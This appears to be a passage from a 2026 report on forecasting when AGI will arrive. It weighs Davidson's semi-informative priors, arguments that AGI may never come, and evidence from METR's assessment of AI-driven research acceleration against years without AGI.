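The 5% threshold is also out of date, because it applied to forecasts made with sixteen years to go. With ten years left and 70 failures, a first-trial probability of 1/100 gives a 5.6% chance of AGI by 2036, and 1/300 gives 2.6%. A figure below 5% no longer requires unusual pessimism.

### What the reviewers said

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who reviewed the report, thought it the most serious attempt at the question he had seen but wouldn't have bet money on its conclusions. He mainly objected to summarising the uncertainty in a single probability. Someone who knows a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about it may both say 50%, even though one knows much more than the other. Halpern would keep a set of forecasts, each with its own weight, instead of averaging them into one number.

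This can change what people should do. Suppose preparing for AGI is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not preparing is worth 1 either way. Suppose also that there are five equally credible forecasts, one that AGI is near and four that it is far away. Averaging them gives preparing an expected value of 0.6, which is less than the 1 from not preparing. But the largest possible regret from preparing is 1, the value lost if AGI is far away, while the largest from not preparing is 2, the value lost if AGI is near. Minimising the largest possible regret, which is close to the rule Halpern favours, therefore means preparing.

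Under Halpern's proposal, years without AGI still shift weight away from the forecasts that made early arrival likely, so the weights of 7.4%, 36% and 56% would stay the same. He would drop only the final step, which turns them into a 5.4% chance of AGI by 2036.

He also worried about what the model omits. A hostile government might restrict AI research, or a country might attack a rival that seemed close to AGI. Any list of such possibilities will be incomplete, and each would change the chance of success from one year to the next. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser also reviewed the report and shared some of the concern about false precision. Davidson accepts much of this and says that digits beyond the first have no real meaning.

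In his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), the economist Robin Hanson complained about the presentation, contrasting an ideal mathematical paper, whose introduction sets out all the assumptions, with papers in which "key assumptions are scattered throughout". The 8% depends on the first-trial probability, the start dates, the weights on the clocks and a forecast of spending, and the first three rest largely on intuition. A reader who sees only the final figure can't tell how much of it comes from the seventy years and how much from those choices.

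### Was there ever a "first trial"?

The harshest criticism came from readers of the explainer on the forum LessWrong, where it appeared as *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*. One reader called the model worthless, arguing that no invention ever had a "first trial" with a meaningful probability of success. In this reader's view, the earliest attempts at any particular invention had essentially no chance, and the chance stayed tiny until the necessary knowledge and materials were in place, after which success quickly became almost inevitable.

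Another reader replied that inventors often succeed by brute force. Thomas Edison tested thousands of materials for the filament of his light bulb, and carbonised cotton would have worked just as well if he had tried it near the start. The critic answered that Edison came very late in the development of electric light. Ancient Greek inventors could not have made an electric light bulb even in hundreds of years. Humphry Davy produced incandescent light in the early nineteenth century, and by Edison's time there were dozens of working designs, the first of them patented some forty years earlier. A constant chance of success per trial may describe Edison's search for a filament, but not the whole history of electric lighting.

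The critic is right about the light bulb, but part of the complaint does not apply, because the forecaster's estimate of the constant chance still falls with every failure. Davidson also concedes that a constant chance is unrealistic. His models with several steps come within a factor of two of the simple model after about fifty years.

If the objection is correct, the long wait is weaker evidence. Attempts that could not have succeeded don't show how hard AGI is for people with better tools, so their failure shouldn't count. This is a reason to start counting years later, which leaves more weight on optimistic hypotheses. The objection also means that forecasters can't use the number of years gone by to predict when the threshold will come. They would need to know which prerequisites are still missing.

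### What has changed since 2021

Davidson thought it might be possible to rule out AGI before 2025 from the state of the technology alone. When he assumed that AGI would not arrive by 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%. His inputs therefore imply 4.6% for someone looking ahead from the end of 2025, but several of those inputs have turned out wrong.

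The largest error concerns spending. His cautious forecast for the largest training run of 2036 was $100 million, which developers passed within a few years, and his central forecast was only $1 billion. He also said AI systems were nowhere near matching people at scientific research, which is harder to maintain since OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Another problem is that the researcher-year clock counts only people, while AI agents now do a growing part of the work.

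Faster growth in computing power changes how much the last six years count. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 operations in 2020. At the fourfold yearly growth that Dwarkesh Patel described in 2025, the largest training run would reach about 10^27 operations in 2026. That is an increase of 3.6 orders of magnitude in six years, more than Davidson's cautious forecast allowed for in sixteen years.

The effect is greatest in the model that starts counting at 10^21 operations and gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 10^41. In this model, the probability of no AGI by x orders of magnitude above the starting point is 20 / (20 + x). In 2020, x was about 2.7, so there had been a 12% chance of AGI by then, and its absence was hardly evidence. At 10^27 operations, x is 6, and the chance that AGI would already have arrived is 23%. Counted this way, developers have run more trials since 2020 than in all the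 years before, so the late start no longer keeps the failures from affecting the model. A forecaster who counts computing power from a late start therefore has to treat the period since 2020 as most of the evidence, while one who counts calendar years can treat it as a small addition to a long wait.

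## How much weight should "never" get, and can waiting confirm it?

People who say that AGI will never come can mean three things. AGI may be impossible in principle. It may be possible but out of reach, because finding a working design would take more knowledge or computation than people will ever have. Or people may be able to build it but never do so, because of a permanent ban, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of interest.

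If AGI is impossible or out of reach, that is already true today, so a forecaster can give this hypothesis a starting weight and update it as the years pass. Prevention of AGI is an event that may or may not happen later, so it needs different treatment.

### Prevention as a competing risk

Statisticians use the term "competing risk" for an event that stops the event of interest from ever happening. In a study of cancer relapses, a fatal heart attack is a competing risk.

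Suppose AGI has a known hazard rate of 0.01 per year and prevention has a rate of 0.005. The chance that prevention comes first is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.01), or one-third. After fifty years with neither, that chance is still one-third because neither rate has changed. By contrast, a one-third weight on AGI being impossible would rise to 45% over the same fifty years.

The difference arises because people would notice a ban or a collapse. A forecaster in year 50 knows that nothing has prevented AGI so far, but this was equally probable whether AGI is easy, hard or impossible, so it does not change the components' weights. Non-arrival makes later prevention more likely only indirectly, by making a long wait more likely. If we add prevention with a rate of 0.005 to the worked example, the chance that it stops an AGI people could have built rises from 15% at the start to 18% in year 50, while the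 never component's weight rises from 20% to 45%.

If a forecaster is unsure how likely prevention is in any given year, they should lower their estimate with each year that passes without it. Loss of interest is a partial exception, because the wait for AGI may help cause prevention by leading investors to give up. A temporary pause in research doesn't count as prevention, because it lowers the yearly chance of AGI only while it lasts.

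The fixed weight on "never" should therefore cover only the possibility that AGI is impossible or out of reach. There are several arguments for making this weight large.

### Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no machine can fully match a human mind. Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic contains formulas that it can't prove but which, in Lucas's words, "we can see to be true". Lucas held that every machine is a concrete version of some formal system, so for any machine there would be a truth that people can see and the machine can't produce.

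The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. He supposed that a formal system F contains every method of proof available to humans. A person who supposes this and trusts human reasoning can see that F is sound, and so can see that a certain formula is true, although F can't prove it even with the supposition added. Penrose concluded that human reasoning can't be F. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes both versions and argues against them.

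The usual reply to Lucas, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that people can prove only that *if* the system is consistent, the formula is true, and a machine can prove that too. To conclude that the formula is true, they would have to know that the system is consistent, which is very hard to establish for anything as complicated as a mind. People also make mistakes and hold contradictory beliefs, and Gödel's theorem doesn't limit a machine that does the same. Even if Lucas were right, a machine might still do virtually every cognitive task as well as a human. Lucas's argument therefore justifies very little weight on "never".

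### Is learning to be human intractable?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human thought is a kind of computation, so they don't consider AGI impossible in principle. They claim to prove that building it from human data is out of reach.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of what people do in different situations. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program of limited size that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance.

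The proof compares this task with a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver sees examples of inputs and outputs, and knows that either a small, efficient program predicts the outputs perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which is true. An earlier theorem implies that no efficient method can do this in every case, given standard assumptions in computer science.

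Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. Someone could run it on the examples from the puzzle and test the resulting program on new ones. The program would beat chance if and only if the outputs were predictable. The method would then solve a puzzle that has no efficient solution, so it can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that an AI built within the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind.

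*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in this proof. Perfect-vs-Chance allows almost any pattern of inputs and outputs, including ones designed to be unlearnable, such as the output of a cryptographic function. The proof therefore shows only that no efficient method can learn *every* pattern, which computer scientists already knew. Human behaviour is one particular pattern with a lot of structure. For example, human chess moves follow the rules of chess.

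Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. Nothing else in the proof has to change, so it would also prove that machines can't learn to classify these photographs, which they can. The same kind of substitution would prove that they can't learn to tell dark images from light ones.

A repaired proof would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that it is one of the patterns that are hard to learn. It would also have to allow for the built-in assumptions that make some learning systems good at particular tasks. For example, the design of image-recognition networks suits them to photographs. Arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including unlearnable ones, may not be enough, because people usually need pen and paper for complicated algorithms, and training data that included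 the written steps could make the learning much easier.

Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof but, as he points out, doesn't show that AGI is feasible. The theorem also doesn't match AGI as defined here, because Dr. Ingenia has to imitate people, whereas an AGI only has to do cognitive tasks as well as they do, by whatever means.

### Can anyone model a mind?

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. Their reason is that computers can only run models, and nobody can build an adequate model of a system as complex as a human being in a natural and social environment.

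Their formal argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same averages as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. Average wealth across all possible outcomes grows by 5% per round. But a gain and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, so almost every player loses about 5% per round in the long run.

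Machine learning relies on new data resembling the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic and keeps changing in ways that break this resemblance, so good results in training don't guarantee good results in new situations.

The lack of a guarantee doesn't make success impossible, however. People also learn from the past and face the same changing world without a guarantee. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the human brain responds adequately to new situations without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. An unpredictable world therefore can't by itself rule out general intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith would also have to show that no machine could have whatever allows brains to cope.

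One reply to Landgrebe and Smith is that the brain is a physical system, and that a universal quantum computer could simulate any such system, according to a principle proposed by the physicist David Deutsch. They answer that this principle is a conjecture, and that nobody could measure the state of the roughly 10^26 interacting particles in a brain. But they don't claim that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable given the right equations and measurements. So despite the word "impossible", their argument is mainly that AGI is out of reach in practice. They also leave open whether a machine could do what a brain does without simulating one in such detail.

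They also dispute that high test scores show general ability. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems from a popular coding test that a strong model had repeatedly failed. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, along with signs that models had seen some of the solutions in training. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad tests don't prove AGI impossible. (Some of the flawed tests rejected correct answers, which made the model look weaker than it was.)

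Their more testable prediction is that machines won't be able to handle material that isn't in their training data. The Navier–Stokes proof by OpenAI's AI is strong evidence against this, because nobody had solved the problem before, so the training data couldn't have contained the solution.

### What brains and evolution show

The human brain is the best evidence that AGI is possible in principle, because it is a physical system with general intelligence. Anyone who thinks no machine could have general intelligence needs to explain what brains have that machines must lack.

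The brain's existence is weaker evidence that people can build such a machine. A common argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should manage it too. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's 2012 paper *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* examines a weakness in this argument. Intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, even if this happened on only one planet in a trillion. Evolution's success on Earth might therefore owe more to luck than to the problem being easy.

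The objection disappears under the self-indication assumption, because intelligence that evolves easily produces more observers, but it keeps some force under the self-sampling assumption. Shulman and Bostrom then look to other species, such as crows and octopuses, which developed impressive problem-solving abilities separately from our ancestors. Humans could have existed even if these species had not developed those abilities. This suggests that many of the steps towards intelligence evolve fairly easily, but it is weaker evidence about the final steps to human level.

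The brain is therefore strong evidence that AGI is possible in principle. It is harder to rule out that AGI is beyond the reach of engineers, who don't have the hundreds of millions of years or the planet full of animals that evolution had.

### How many experts answer "never"?

Few recent surveys report how many experts think AGI will never come. The newest survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), polled its panel in April and May. Most experts expected AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2050. The survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms a professional in the top 10% on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. It asked whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, so a sceptical answer could mean either "never" or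 "after 2100".

Fortune (2025) reported that over three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Those respondents may still expect AGI from another approach.

The 2023 survey with a median of 2047 can't supply a figure for "never" either. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each participant's answers and averaged the results. Every gamma distribution eventually reaches 100%, so the combined forecast gives "never" no weight, whatever the participants believed. The 50% point also depended on how the question was worded. It was 17 years away for participants who named a year for a given probability, and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities for fixed years.

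The most useful figures are older and come from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which reports a survey of 170 people in 2012 and 2013. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, or ticked "never".

| Probability asked about | Share who ticked "never" | Weight on "never" this implies |
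|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | Above 90% |
| 50% | 4.1% | Above 50% |
| 90% | 16.5% | Above 10% |

Someone who ticks "never" for 90% is saying that their probability of the machines ever coming stays below 90%, not that the machines will never come. If the answers are consistent, the respondents' average weight on "never" was between about 4% and 18%. Some answers may be inconsistent, because 17.8% of respondents also said that no research method would ever contribute to building such machines.

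Müller and Bostrom also report results from a 2006 conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth meeting. Asked when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence, 41% of 123 people answered "never". Simulating every aspect of human intelligence is a higher bar than AGI. On the same day, only 14% said that people would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought. The difference between 2006 and 2012 could therefore come from the questions rather than a change of opinion.

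These samples aren't representative of everyone with relevant knowledge. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their field. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the response rate ranged from 10% among members of a Greek AI association to 65% among attendees of AGI conferences.

Respondents to both the Müller and Bostrom survey and the 2023 question had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Their answers therefore mostly exclude prevention, and can help a forecaster set the fixed weight. Davidson's initial weight of 10% or 20% is compatible with these answers, although they can't confirm it. The respondents already knew about the long wait, so anyone who uses their answers as a prior for 1956 and then updates on the wait counts it twice. There is a strong case that AGI is possible in principle, so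 most of the fixed weight should go to AGI being out of reach.

### The limit on what waiting can do

A year without AGI is certain if AGI is impossible or out of reach, so the update rule reduces to

posterior weight = prior weight / S(t)

The weight on "never" can grow a lot only if the forecaster originally thought a wait this long was very unlikely.

For a prior weight of 1% to reach 50%, S(t) has to fall to 2%. The never component accounts for half of that 2%, which leaves 1% for the other components, out of the 99% they started with. Together, they must have given AGI about a 99% chance of arriving by now. A larger prior needs less help:

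| Prior weight on "never" | Chance the other components must have given AGI by now for "never" to reach 50% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99% |
| 5% | 95% |
| 10% | 89% |
| 20% | 75% |

In 1956, hardly anyone could have justified 99% confidence that AGI would arrive within seventy years. So someone who now thinks AGI is probably impossible because of the long wait must have started with substantial weight on "never" or too much confidence in the alternatives.

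### Why optimists can end up with lower forecasts

Davidson tested this by giving "AGI is impossible" a 20% weight in 1956 and the remaining 80% to his usual rule. The 2026 column extends his calculation by six years.

| First-trial probability | Weight on "impossible" in 2020 | Weight on "impossible" in 2026 | Chance of AGI by 2036, seen from 2020, if "impossible" gets no weight | The same, with 20% initial weight on "impossible" |
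|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 21% | 21% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 24% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 30% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 38% | 12% | 7.9% |
| 1/20 | 52% | 54% | 16% | 7.7% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 69% | 18% | 5.9% |

If the forecaster gives no weight to "impossible", a higher first-trial probability always raises the forecast chance of AGI by 2036. If "impossible" starts with a 20% weight, the forecast peaks at about 8.2%, for a first-trial probability of around 1/33, and then falls. Under Laplace's rule, which has a first-trial probability of 1/2, the weight on "impossible" ends up at 94% and the forecast is only 1.1%.

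The forecast is the weight on AGI being possible multiplied by the chance of AGI by 2036 if it is possible. Raising the first-trial probability from 1/50 to 1/10 increases that chance from 12% to 18%, but it cuts the weight on AGI being possible from 63% to 33%. This is because the easier AGI was expected to be, the better impossibility explains 64 years without it, compared with a long run of bad luck.

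Davidson notes that the table may exaggerate the effect, because someone who adds the possibility of failure might choose a higher first-trial probability to compensate. The result also depends on which alternatives the forecaster allows. In the worked example, much of the weight that the fast component loses goes to the slow component instead of to "never".

### Telling slow from never

In the worked example, waiting without AGI quickly rules out the fast component but barely separates slow from never. Each year without AGI multiplies the odds of slow against never by e^(-λ), where λ is the slow component's hazard rate. Starting from even odds, reaching ten to one in favour of never takes ln(10) / λ years, or about 2.3 / λ.

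| If AGI is possible but slow | Years of waiting for ten-to-one odds |
|---|---|
| Constant rate of 1% a year | 230 |
| Constant rate of 0.1% a year | 2,300 |
| Davidson's rule, first-trial probability 1/100 | 890 |
| Rate of 1% that grows by 10% a year with effort | 32 |

The wait is longer under Davidson's rule than under a constant 1% yearly chance because the rule lowers the yearly chance after each failure. Growing effort shortens the wait considerably, but effort then has to reach about 24 times its original level.

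When the yearly chance of AGI arriving is very low, the distinction between "slow" and "never" mostly disappears. A one-in-a-million chance each year isn't strictly "never", but we couldn't tell the difference by waiting any plausible length of time.

The distinction between slow and never matters little for plans about the next few years. In the worked example, moving ten percentage points of weight from slow to never lowers the chance of AGI within ten years by about one point and the chance within a century by about six.

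### Cure models and the single patient

Medical statisticians have a similar problem when a treatment cures some patients and only delays relapse in others. They use "cure models", in which the share of patients without a relapse after t years is

S(t) = π + (1 − π)S₁(t)

Here π is the share who are cured (the weight on "never" in the worked example) and S₁(t) is the survival curve for everyone else.

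Statisticians estimate π from the level at which the curve flattens out, which requires many patients and a long follow-up. Suppose treatment A cures 40% of patients, and the rest relapse at a rate of 0.5 per year. Treatment B cures nobody, but 44% of its patients relapse at a rate of only 0.02 per year and the rest at 0.5.

| Years after treatment | No relapse, treatment A | No relapse, treatment B |
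|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 63% |
| 5 | 45% | 44% |
| 20 | 40% | 29% |
| 50 | 40% | 16% |

After five years, even a trial with 1,000 patients on each treatment couldn't reliably tell these curves apart, and treatment B would look like a partial cure. After twenty years, a few hundred patients on each would usually be enough.

Waiting for AGI is like running a trial with one patient, who hasn't relapsed yet. A cure model, which estimates the share of patients who will never relapse, fits such a trial best when that share is 100%, whether the follow-up has lasted a week or seventy years. The weight a forecaster gives "never" therefore depends heavily on their prior.

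If someone compiled a list of other ambitious technologies, including the failures, it might help set the prior weight on "never". But the list would have the same problem with follow-up, because a goal that people have pursued for a century without success may be impossible or may only be late.

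## How much does a year without AGI count beside visible progress?

So far, this report has covered only one kind of evidence, the absence of AGI. Forecasters can also see what AI systems do and how quickly they improve, and in 2026 this has changed many forecasts far more than another year without AGI has. Forecasters can compare the two kinds of evidence using likelihood ratios.

In the worked example, a year without AGI multiplies the odds of fast against slow by 0.914. If a piece of progress is L times as probable under fast as under slow, it multiplies the same odds by L. It therefore cancels ln(L) / 0.09 years of waiting:

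| L | Odds of fast against slow, starting from even | Years without AGI that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | 1.09 to 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 to 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3 to 1 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 to 1 | 26 |

However, L is much harder to determine than 0.914, which follows from the forecast itself because each component's survival curve gives the probability of a year without AGI. The worked example doesn't give the probability that AI will write most of a company's code by 2026, so the forecaster has to estimate it separately under both the fast and slow hypotheses. Even impressive progress has an L of 1 if it would be just as likely with AGI decades away.

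Anything a forecaster was already nearly sure would happen also has an L close to 1. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin (2026) notes that the length of tasks AI can complete had kept doubling every four months. He found this impressive but had expected it, so it didn't change his forecast.

### A forecast that moved in both directions

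The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is a useful case because it revises its forecasts often and gives its reasons. It uses three milestones:

- An Automated Coder is AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.
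- Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work. This is a higher bar than AGI, which only has to match a human.

The forecasts of two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, changed as follows:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
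| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The dates for Automated Coder are medians. The last row is for a harder milestone, so the change between August and November was larger than it looks.

Before these revisions, the forecasts had moved later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, was 2028 when the scenario came out in April 2025. By the start of 2026, his median for full coding automation, which should come before an intelligence explosion, was late 2029.

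The absence of AGI can't explain this, because the scenario had no AGI before 2027 and a 2025 without it was nearly certain either way. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress had been roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. For example, the scenario predicted a best score of 85% on one coding benchmark by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. Lifland and Kokotajlo had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research. Visible progress can therefore favour the slow hypothesis if it is slower than the fast hypothesis predicts.

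In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the dates forward again, mainly because of METR's measurements of coding tasks. New models had kept to the faster trend seen since 2024, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for task length from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the length of task that an AI must complete reliably to count as an Automated Coder, from three years of human work to one. That change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new pace. He based it on his judgement of how good a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, seemed to be. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability.

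The project also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who still expected to automate their own work soon. It argued that if nobody at these companies expected Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it would arrive by then, so the fact that some do expect it must count slightly in favour of that date.

By August the group had a method that relied less on task length. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 and assumed that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months until uplift reaches 20, the level he expected of an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. That is 21 months, which gives May 2028. His overall median was earlier, partly because the full model lets AI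 speed up its own development.

The starting value of 2 is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The November revision came mostly from one report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the result: scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On that guess, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of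 about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

This implies that AI is helping researchers by a factor of much more than 1.7. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Capabilities improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If each normally contributes half of the progress and only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for smaller effects and estimates a factor of 4 to 9, then raises this to perhaps 10 because the easiest improvements get used up faster.

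Less than three months earlier, Lifland and colleagues' model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs. They then applied Bayes' rule by keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. In these futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

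This filtering assumes that one of the simulated futures is roughly right. So few of them match what happened that the model itself may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

Lifland's forecasts give a rough idea of the likelihood ratio. In August he gave Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030, so his probability of the harder milestone by the end of 2027 was probably no more than 20%. Three months later he thought the harder milestone was likely by then, which means at least 50%. Moving to 50% requires a likelihood ratio of 4 from 20%, or 9 from 10%. In the worked example, 15 to 24 years without AGI would cancel a shift of that size. METR's report accounted for only part of the change, but the forecasters called it the biggest single source.

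### What the redactions do to the evidence

Readers of METR's report can't check much of it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other companies.

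A small chance of error greatly reduces the strength of surprising evidence. Suppose the probability that AI is speeding up progress this much is 20% if AGI is near and 2% if it is far off. If METR's estimate is certainly right, the likelihood ratio L is 10. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that METR would report such a speed-up even if there weren't one. The probability of the report becomes 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 24% if AGI is near and 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.9% if it is far off. L drops to 3.5, so the report offsets about 14 years without AGI instead of 26.

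A forecaster can also give progress too much weight by counting the same fact several times. Anthropic's staff surveys, its own estimates and METR's report all concern one speed-up at one company, so their likelihood ratios can't be multiplied as if the sources were independent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic had published an estimate of the speed-up, a factor of at least 1.5, six weeks before METR's report. He changed his forecast only slightly in response to METR because he had already made the larger change.

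Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the METR report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A doubling of the pace of progress without faster growth in computing power counts heavily against the view that a shortage of chips makes extra labour nearly useless. It is weak evidence on whether the shortage will start to matter later, because a 2026 speed-up is about equally likely in both cases.

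### The shift on Metaculus

The average forecast wait for AGI on the forecasting platform Metaculus also fell, from about 50 years to about 5, over the first half of the 2020s. The passing of time accounts for at most five years of that 45-year drop, since someone who expects AGI on a fixed date has one year less to wait each year.

If we assume a constant yearly chance of AGI and treat these waits as averages, that chance rose from 2% to 20%. Five years without AGI would have lowered it, as in the worked example, where the yearly chance falls from 4.4% to 3.4%. Almost all of the fall in the expected wait must therefore have come from something other than waiting. Progress in AI is the obvious candidate, but the group of people answering such questions also changes over time, so the average forecast can shift even if nobody changes their mind.

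### Why visible progress may mislead

Benchmark results can improve quickly without showing how far away AGI is. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), an interview recorded in July, Ord argues that AI systems repeatedly go from poor to near-perfect scores on a test, and then people notice another ability the systems lack. There may be one more missing ability to notice, or ten. Even a perfect forecast of METR's task lengths wouldn't tell us when AGI will arrive, because nobody knows what length corresponds to AGI.

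In terms of likelihood ratios, Ord's point is that benchmark gains are also probable under the slow hypothesis. Suppose AI had a 90% chance of reaching some level in mathematics by now if AGI is near, and a 70% chance if AGI still needs several conceptual breakthroughs. Reaching that level gives an L of only 1.3, which offsets the evidence from less than three years without AGI.

Ord and Wiblin suspect that recent progress is concentrated in areas where a computer can check the answer. Developers can let a model attempt a coding or mathematics problem many times and reinforce whatever works. They can't easily do the same for running a business, where the results of a decision may take months to appear. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm managed by an AI system, which ordered 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them. After two months the café's bank balance had fallen from $18,000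 to $2,000. Wiblin calls this a partial success, since the café did open and serve coffee, and most new cafés run by humans fail too.

He also warns against reading too much into METR's task lengths. The humans in the comparison were new to the software they worked on, and someone who knew it well might need as little as a tenth of the time. The usual measure is the task length at which a model succeeds only half the time. METR's rule of thumb is that a model always succeeds at about a third of tasks of that length and never succeeds at another third, no matter how many times it tries.

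Wiblin still concluded that the evidence from the first half of 2026 had moved the expected arrival of AGI about a year earlier. Ord gave 2038 as his median for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world or at least double the pace of science.

Events since July have weakened one part of the sceptical case. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had delivered about six months of normal progress in three, but the next model seemed to return to the old pace. Wiblin suspected a one-off gain from training a much larger model, and said in advance that renewed acceleration would be a big deal. METR's estimate suggests that progress has since accelerated again. Mowshowitz notes that a single jump could still explain the scores of publicly released models, but not the full set of scores once METR includes unreleased models.

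The doubts about tasks that require judgement have held up better. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

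The strongest evidence of 2026 is therefore about automating the parts of AI research that have clear measures of success. It bears on AGI to the extent that automated research would supply the abilities AI still lacks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted this part of METR's analysis too.

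### When a year without AGI becomes strong evidence

A year without AGI counts most heavily against very short forecasts, such as the 35–65% chance that Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI of arriving before 2028. If a forecaster gives AGI a 65% chance of arriving in the next twelve months and it doesn't arrive, the 35% on later dates and "never" has to grow to 100%, so the forecaster must multiply each of those probabilities by 1 / 0.35, or almost three. A 5% probability that AGI never comes would become 14%. In the worked example, the weight on "never" takes 98 years to grow by the same factor.

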